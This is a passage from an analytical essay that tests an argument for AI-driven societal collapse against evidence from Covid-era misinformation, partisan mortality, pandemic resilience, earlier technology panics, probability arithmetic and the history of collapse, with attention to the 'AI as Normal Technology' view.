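De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, think the design may have inflated this result. Participants saw five false items in a row, and after each one they had to say whether it made them less inclined to have the vaccine. De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran three experiments without telling participants that the subject was misinformation. In one, 1,269 unvaccinated people each read three headlines, and for those in the test groups one of the three was an invented vaccine story. Seeing it did not change their intention to get vaccinated. In another, people who saw the same false headline several times believed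 it more but were still about as willing to have the vaccine.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Loomba's participants were judging a vaccine that did not exist yet. De Saint Laurent's team began six months after vaccines came into use, so opinions had already had time to settle. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reviewed such experiments and judged the average effect on intentions to be small.

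### A true story that 55 million people saw

A claim that has a small effect on each person can still do great harm if enough people see it. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand multiplied the persuasive effect of vaccine stories by the number of people who saw them on Facebook. They first tested the headlines of 130 stories on thousands of people. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. They then used crowd ratings and language software to estimate the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

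Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most harm per view. False claims, such as that the vaccine contained microchips, lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. But CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts* reports that flagged links received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Spread across Facebook's roughly 233 million American users, that is about 0.04 views each, which would lower intention by about 0.06 points per user (0.04 × 1.5). The researchers estimated 0.05 points.

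Stories that fact-checkers had not flagged, but that still cast doubt on the vaccine, had an estimated effect of 2.28 points per user, about 46 times that of flagged falsehoods. The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article, which received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that the government was investigating. The headline was accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on Facebook probably never opened it.

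An exploratory calculation by Allen and colleagues suggests that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen these sceptical stories. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between the two types of story, because the persuasion tests measured what people intended just after reading a headline, and many who saw the stories on Facebook may already have decided against the vaccine. The study also covers only links, so it misses rumours spread as photographs, videos or plain text.

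These findings suggest that reach matters more than realism for AI fakes. A fake twice as persuasive as the flagged stories, with the same audience, would have lowered vaccination intentions by about 0.1 points per user, still a small fraction of the effect of true but misleading stories. The findings also suggest that removing fakes would leave most of the harm in place, because much of it came from ordinary newspapers. However, the fakes may have had a small audience partly because Facebook reduced the spread of links its fact-checkers had flagged, and Facebook's owner, Meta, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025.

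### Party loyalty and deaths in the United States

Americans' response to the virus soon depended on their politics. *The health costs of losing political representation* describes research that tracked 15 million smartphones and found less social distancing in Republican counties, followed by more infections and deaths.

During the pandemic's first year, the higher death rate shifted from Democratic-leaning to Republican-leaning areas, according to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*. The worst-hit places were at first Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections, and then, from May to September 2020, Republican counties with large Hispanic and Black populations. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones, even after the researchers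 adjusted for poverty and similar disadvantages.

Vaccines then widened the political difference. By autumn 2021, about 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to polls by KFF, a health research group. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations, so it could compare individual voters instead of counties. It measured excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years.

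Republican and Democratic voters had similar rates of excess death until vaccines were open to all adults. After that, the rate was 7.7 percentage points, or 43%, higher among Republicans, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports. This implies about 18% more deaths than expected among Democrats and 26% among Republicans. The timing and the larger gap in counties with lower vaccination rates both point to vaccination as the cause. But Wallace and colleagues, who did the study, had no record of who had been vaccinated or what each person died of, and the gap came mostly from Ohio.

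Some of the difference may have little to do with Covid. In *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, Elder and O'Brian (2026) used a long-running study of Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, illness killed 0.2% of those who called themselves very liberal, and the rate was 1.14 percentage points higher among the very conservative. Covid accounted for only about 0.3 points of that gap. This split is uncertain because few people died, but conservatives' health had been worsening relative to liberals' since before the pandemic, partly because less healthy people were becoming conservative.

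A similar pattern appeared in Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro played down the virus. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that municipalities with more Bolsonaro voters had higher peaks of excess deaths.

KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. Some of those who died had trouble getting a dose or had a medical reason to refuse one, so distrust does not explain all of these deaths. But the timing of the party gap is good evidence that distrust and division led to many thousands of them. Even the full 234,000 would be 0.07% of the population, a terrible loss that did not threaten the country's ability to supply food or keep order.

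### What kept running

**Food.** In spring 2020, outbreaks among workers closed enough American meat plants to cut the country's pig slaughter capacity by about 40%. Most of that capacity was back within weeks, but a congressional inquiry found that at least 269 workers at five large meat companies died of Covid in the first year of the pandemic. The share of American households that struggled to afford enough food was 10.5% in 2020, the same as in 2019. Poorer countries did worse, and the United Nations initially estimated that 118 million more people worldwide went hungry in 2020 than in 2019.

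**Power.** Lockdowns cut electricity demand by 15% or more in several countries, which made the grid easier to run. The main danger was that the few people trained to run a control room would all fall ill, so New York's grid operator had some of them live on site for weeks. Extreme cold caused the worst American power failure of the period, in Texas in February 2021. The cold cut off power to more than four million homes and, by the state's count, killed 246 people, but most of the power was back within days.

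**Payments and income.** Cards, cash machines and bank transfers kept working. The Federal Reserve bought roughly $1 trillion of government bonds within weeks to calm the markets, and the Treasury sent about 160 million payments to households by early June 2020. Many applicants for state unemployment benefits waited months, and federal auditors later estimated that fraud had cost the programmes between $100 billion and $135 billion. Even so, the US poverty rate, counting government benefits as income, fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2021. Britain paid most of the wages for 11.7 million jobs at one time or another so that employers would not cut them.

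Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain gave its first dose of a fully tested vaccine on 8 December. The fastest vaccine developed before that, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. A later estimate by John Ioannidis and colleagues put the total at only about 2.5 million by late 2024, so the vaccines clearly saved lives, but it is uncertain how many.

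Sri Lanka came much closer to failure. The government cut taxes, the pandemic then ended the country's tourist income, and a ban on chemical fertiliser in 2021 ruined harvests. The country defaulted on its debts in 2022, people queued for days for fuel, and protesters drove the president out of the country. These crises compounded one another in the way the collapse argument describes. But parliament chose a new president within days, the International Monetary Fund lent money, and the economy was growing again by late 2023.

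### What recovered and what did not

American employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, and unemployment reached 14.8%. Employment recovered by the middle of 2022, a little over two years later, compared with more than six years after the 2008 financial crisis. Government spending helped, but so did the fact that many layoffs were temporary. In April 2020, 78% of unemployed Americans expected their employers to call them back. Employers would not be able to do that after a slump that permanently eliminated the jobs.

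Other measures recovered more slowly, or not at all:

| United States | Before | Worst or later reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 78.8 years (2019) | 76.4 (2021) | 79.0 (2024) |
| Average maths score at about age 13 | 282 (2019) | 274 (2022) | 274 (2024) |
| At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 86% (2019) | 73% (2023) | 77% (2025) |
| Children starting school with both measles doses | 95.2% (2019–20) | 93.1% (2022–23) | 92.5% (2024–25) |

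The confidence figures come from Pew Research Center, which had found 76% in 2016. Confidence rose before the pandemic and has since fallen back to about its 2016 level. Other surveys show a steeper fall. In one series covering all 50 states, the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Trust was unusually high in April 2020, when people were applauding nurses from their windows, so the comparison exaggerates the loss.

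In Elder and O'Brian's 2024 survey of 21,751 Americans, Republicans and Trump voters trusted their personal doctors less and were less likely to follow their advice. The differences were only about three points on a 100-point scale, but they extended to illnesses unrelated to Covid.

Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, has continued to fall. KFF found that 63% of adults trusted it for reliable information about vaccines in September 2023 and 47% in January 2026. Much of the recent fall was among Democrats, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed the agency's vaccine advisers in 2025. These Democrats were reacting to a change in the agency, so better information would not have prevented their loss of trust.

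### Resilient societies or spent reserves

Some people conclude from this record that modern societies are tougher than the collapse argument assumes. These societies kept food, power and money moving even as millions of people died and schools and workplaces closed. Laboratories can also now design a vaccine within days of getting a virus's genetic sequence.

Others think governments got through the pandemic by using up reserves they have not replaced. US federal debt held by the public rose from 79% of annual output in 2019 to about 100% in 2020 and has stayed near that level. Nearly half the staff of state and local health departments left between 2017 and 2021. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting officials' powers in a health emergency. In 2025 the federal government cancelled about $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been developed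 fastest.

The evidence suggests that essential services in rich countries were resilient, since their failures were local and brief. Evidence of depleted reserves comes mainly from public health in the United States. Debt is a weaker example because the government can still borrow, though at higher interest rates than in 2020. Several of the losses also resulted from political choices that later governments could reverse.

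Measles is an early test of whether the lost trust matters for other diseases. About 95% of people must be immune to stop it from spreading, and immunity in American schools has fallen below that level. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 cases, the most since 1992, and three people died.

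## Whether the same story could be told of any technology

Most of the rumours and distrust that led to deaths during the pandemic had nothing to do with AI. This is a problem for the collapse argument, because a story of failing trust and compounding harm seems to work about as well without AI. Critics can call it a general-purpose catastrophe story, an argument so flexible that it fits almost any large change and is hard to disprove. Their complaint combines four objections, which a reader can accept or reject separately: other technologies fit the story but did not cause a collapse, the story needs too many steps to be likely, no evidence could refute it, and the evidence offered for it shows disruption, which falls far short of collapse.

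### Radio, television and trade in AI's place

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Orben (2020) follows similar alarms from novels through comics and television to social media, and finds the same four stages each time. People blame a new technology for a problem that already worries them. Politicians gain by appearing tough on the technology, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start from nothing, because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they finish, the worry moves to a newer technology. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and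 his work helped to bring in laws restricting them. Teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on television and video games.

One way to test the collapse argument is to ask whether it would also have applied to earlier technologies. Some of those technologies did serious harm. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that one radio station's broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Robert Putnam blamed television for perhaps a quarter of the decline in American civic life.

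| | Jobs | Information | Political division | Time with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Few lost | Nazi and Rwandan propaganda | Severe in some countries | Little evidence of harm |
| Television | Few lost | Mixed effects | Some effect | Probably less civic life |
| Chinese imports | Up to 2.4 million lost in the US | No direct effect | More polarised elections | Fewer marriages |
| Internet | Newspapers, shops, travel agents | Cheap rumours, fewer reporters | Disputed | Disputed |

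The first step of the argument, that a change causes harm, is plausible in every row. The second, that harms feed one another, fits the imports well, since lost jobs affected both elections and families. The last two steps fail, because the United States went through all four changes and still provided food, order and health care. Rwanda did lose order in 1994, but through a civil war and a planned massacre in which radio was one of several instruments. So a plausible account of the early steps is poor evidence that collapse will follow.

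This objection has its own weakness, because a list of technology panics leaves out alarms that proved right. In the 1920s the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. The United States allowed it anyway and did not finish banning it from road fuel until 1996. Orben also observes that earlier panics ended because attention shifted to something newer, not because evidence had calmed people, so the fading of a worry doesn't show that it was groundless. Most of her cases concern children's leisure, which has little bearing on whether AI will cause job losses.

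### Speed, breadth and judgement

Defenders of the collapse argument can reply that AI spreads faster than radio or trade, affects more parts of life, and replaces judgement as well as labour.

The first difference is smaller than it looks. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 1.5 million a year later and 44 million by 1940. ChatGPT spread much faster, reaching 1.2 billion weekly users in four years, but people use it lightly. In 1936, children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. In August 2026, employed Americans used generative AI for a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

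A better reply is that AI could plausibly affect all four channels, while each change in the table strongly affected only one or two. The more channels a technology affects, the more chances it has to start a feedback loop. However, the measured effects of AI in each channel are still weaker than the worst effects in the table.

People also feared that earlier technologies would weaken their judgement. Orben notes that philosophers in ancient Greece worried about the effects of writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will give people the appearance of wisdom without the reality, and teachers now say much the same about chatbots. But writing could not turn down an insurance claim or draft a court ruling. If AI can do these things, and can also do the new jobs that displaced people would move into, the comparison with earlier technologies fails. Whether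 that comparison holds was also the main point in dispute over Citrini's scenario.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, have the most developed rival account. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they place AI alongside electricity and the internet. Narayanan told the online magazine Persuasion that AI may still change society as much as the industrial revolutions did. They expect the change to take decades.

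They separate three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, and organisations rearrange their work around the products. The last stage is slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected sepsis.

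Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the collapse argument about several of AI's likely harms, including job losses in particular occupations, a polluted information supply, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these become "far more important" than the risk of a system escaping control. They compare their concern with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but note that her account still depends largely on malicious actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they think companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests are enough to cause the harm. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, so they disagree with the collapse argument about pace and outcome.

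The evidence on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024. By August 2026 the share was 5.3%, which is at least 50% higher and possibly ten times as high, if the two surveys measured the same thing. That is fast for a technology that was supposed to take decades to spread. But the share had fallen since May, so growth has not been steady.

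In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but rejected their view of the dangers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He thinks AI is not a normal technology because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't foresee, which could justify governments in keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. They rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, when malicious programs began to spread across the internet, people kept their computers and improved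 software testing, updates and browsers.

Their concession also matters beyond crime. Slow adoption limits job loss, because an employer has to reorganise before it can do without staff. It hardly limits fabricated news or companion chatbots, which one person can use immediately on a phone. Two of the four channels therefore have little of the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, although large effects have also been hardest to find in those two.

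Resilience also depends on legislatures, regulators and public agencies doing ordinary work well, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at this. Even on transparency and auditing, where both camps agree, they could point to no concrete federal action. If the collapse argument is right that institutions are weakening, this remedy gets harder to apply each year. However, they attribute the poor performance to decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure, which began long before chatbots.

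Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI belongs in the same class as earlier inventions. This is logically correct, but anyone who claims that AI is different still has to show it. The essay's standard for "abnormal" is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any other technology has, and a society could go through that without collapsing.

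### Multiplying the steps

Suppose collapse requires six things: AI does large harm through several channels, the harms feed one another, the checks that would limit them fail, institutions weaken faster than they recover, a shock arrives while they are weak, and the damage lasts. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This is easy to miss in a detailed scenario, because each added detail makes the story more vivid while lowering its probability.

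In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver applied the same arithmetic to Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was flawed because a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the fourth should go up.

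The same correction applies to collapse. The right figure for each step is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened, and a country whose brakes have already failed is more likely than most to have failing institutions. Imagine an even chance that modern societies are fragile, in which case each step has an 80% probability, or sturdy, in which case each has 20%. Someone who considered any single step would still put it at 50%. But the chance of all six is now

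0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%

which is about eight times the first answer.

Defenders can also say that there are many routes to collapse. Ten independent routes with a 1.6% chance each would give about a 15% chance that at least one leads to collapse. But the routes in the collapse argument are not independent, because they all pass through the same final steps. If every route needs weakened institutions, a shock while they are weak, and lasting damage, and each of those has an independent 50% chance, the total can't exceed 12.5%, however many routes there are. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking one essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, and that estimating the total risk also requires looking at other routes and at weaknesses the routes share.

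None of these percentages is a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that numerical estimates of AI risk have no foundation, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If so, the reassuring 1.6% is as baseless as the alarming figures. The arithmetic still helps identify which steps to dispute. Someone who has good reason to doubt one of the shared final steps doesn't need to dispute most of the others.

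### What would count against the story

People who make the collapse argument seem able to count any bad news as support and to explain away most good news. If fewer employers hire young people for AI-exposed jobs, they can cite that as evidence. If the gap between those jobs and others narrows, they can say that AI may have started to affect the others. If an election goes well, they can say that trust may be declining in ways surveys don't detect. Orben describes the same response in earlier panics, when critics were told that the real effects would take many more years to appear. Claims of delayed harm are hard to rebut because they are sometimes true, as they were of leaded petrol.

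Defenders of this argument have said little about what would change their minds. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say what measurement would count as safe. Citrini's memo is much easier to test because it gives dates and numbers. American job openings in October 2026 were well above its figure, which counts against its timetable.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and more research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, since no measurement today would reveal how leaders will behave. The risk of runaway compounding is more like the asteroid risk, because measuring the links could show whether the loop gain, the share of a harm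 that comes back as new harm, is well below 1 or close to it, at least under present conditions.

The argument is therefore testable if its defenders commit themselves to tests in advance. Some possible ones are:

| Claim | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI destroys jobs on a large scale | By 2030, employment in AI-exposed jobs is growing as fast as in other jobs at every age |
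| The harms feed one another | Areas that lose the most jobs to AI grow no more divided or distrustful than similar areas |
| Institutions weaken faster than they recover | Courts, newspapers and universities regain staff, money or trust while AI use spreads |
| Weakened societies fail under ordinary shocks | Countries with the most AI-related harm get through epidemics and blackouts as well as others do |

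The rival view also needs to be testable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* also lists a June 2026 essay arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, a claim that can be checked over time. But a timescale of "decades" makes the view hard to disprove soon, and a burst of rapid adoption could always be interpreted as the steep part of a slow curve.

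### From disruption to collapse

Historical research supports the last two steps of the collapse argument, slow weakening and then a trigger, better than anything written about AI does. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and rules, and that each addition eventually brings less benefit than the one before. A society that spends all it has on keeping itself going can then fall to a shock it would once have survived. Roman emperors who needed to pay their armies, for example, cut the silver content of their main coin from nearly 100% to less than 5% over about three centuries.

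Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge surveyed more than 400 societies over 5,000 years for *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that inequality and competition among elites usually weakened states before a war, drought or disease brought them down. Bales's account of unemployment and elite rivalry works the same way. Tainter's and Kemp's explanations don't depend on computers, so they make the mechanism more credible but don't clarify AI's particular role in it.

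States often ended without a collapse in food supply or order. Kemp and other researchers studied 324 premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose for about two centuries after a state's founding and then levelled off. Many of these states were conquered, after which farmers paid taxes to a new ruler. Ordinary people sometimes benefited, and Kemp points to evidence that people grew taller after Rome fell. He expects a modern collapse to be worse, because states have nuclear weapons and few people now know how to grow their own food.

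Recovery has usually depended on outsiders or on something that survived locally. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the ability to write. They regained it about four centuries later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from present-day Lebanon. Somalia's government fell in 1991, a famine the next year killed more than 200,000 people, and the country had no permanent, internationally recognised government until 2012. In the meantime, Somaliland, in the north, built its own courts, police and currency, largely through agreements between clan elders.

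Tainter thought that a single modern state could not collapse for long, because allies or rivals would prop it up or absorb it, and that any future collapse would therefore be worldwide. Somalia is a partial counterexample. But if he is right about most countries, one badly governed country with severe AI-related harm would probably get help. After a worldwide failure, there would be no outside society to borrow from, as the Greeks borrowed the alphabet from the Phoenicians.

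Sienicki and Sienicki turn the distance between disaster and permanent ruin into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that AI leads to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* the probability that humanity, after such a catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The existential risk that comes through catastrophe is then

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 95%, the risk is 0.5%. If *Q* is 50%, the risk is 5%. Evidence about recovery can therefore change the estimate as much as evidence about AI, although researchers have gathered far less of it on the scale that matters. The formula leaves out the possibility that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, which Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for this outcome.

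Aviation, medicine and nuclear power developed standards and regulators, which shows that institutions can adapt to new technology. But a regulator can improve every year and still fall behind if the systems it oversees improve faster. Even a long collapse doesn't prove an irreversible one, because a society that has not recovered by some date may still recover later. Societal collapse only requires a rapid and lasting loss, not a permanent one, but the evidence on jobs, elections and companions doesn't come close to showing even that.

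### Whether generality is a fault

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, includes a deliberately general argument that AI will have very large effects, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. The project's fuller version, *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), concludes only that AI is especially worth trying to influence. AI Impacts itself raises the obvious objections. Electricity production also has enormous effects, but nobody considers power companies an existential threat for that reason. It is also unclear what counts as one development, because anyone can make a change look bigger by grouping several together. In the fuller version, AI Impacts concedes that the argument is a rule of thumb that "isn't strictly true".

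An argument that fits many cases can still be sound. "Driving faster makes a crash more likely" applies to every car and is a good reason to look at the speedometer, but it can't show that a particular car will crash. Similarly, the argument from large effects is a reason to study AI closely, but the collapse argument goes wrong when it uses that general argument as evidence for a specific chain from layoffs to collapse.

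A clean record does not prove safety either. Suppose that ten technologies since 1800 have changed society as deeply as electricity did, and that none led to worldwide collapse. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. This gives (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%, for the next technology. The estimate is crude because the rule initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely and counts the ten technologies as equally dangerous. Starting from the assumption that collapse is rare would give a much smaller figure. Ten cases without collapse are too few to rule out a risk of several per cent, but they give no reason to expect collapse.

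### Attention to present harms

Critics also charge that stories of catastrophe draw attention away from people AI is harming now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, present harms concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't cover research budgets or legislators' time, where one topic can more easily crowd out another.

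The charge is even weaker against the collapse argument, which rests almost entirely on present harms. A more likely mistake in that argument is that it attributes too much to AI. Orben cites the view that panics about media let politicians avoid harder questions about racial justice, economic opportunity and schools. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating older dangers as AI dangers and then funding only remedies aimed at AI. A perfect filter for fabricated stories, for example, would have done little to raise vaccination rates in 2021. A 23-year-old who can't find office work needs much the same help whether the cause is a chatbot, remote work or interest rates.

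Some measures make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting the free press and fair labour markets however AI turns out, since other shocks will come. Their case against drastic government action concerns systems that might become dangerous later. A reviewer in Jotwell points out that this argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, including misinformation, deepfakes and the displacement of workers.
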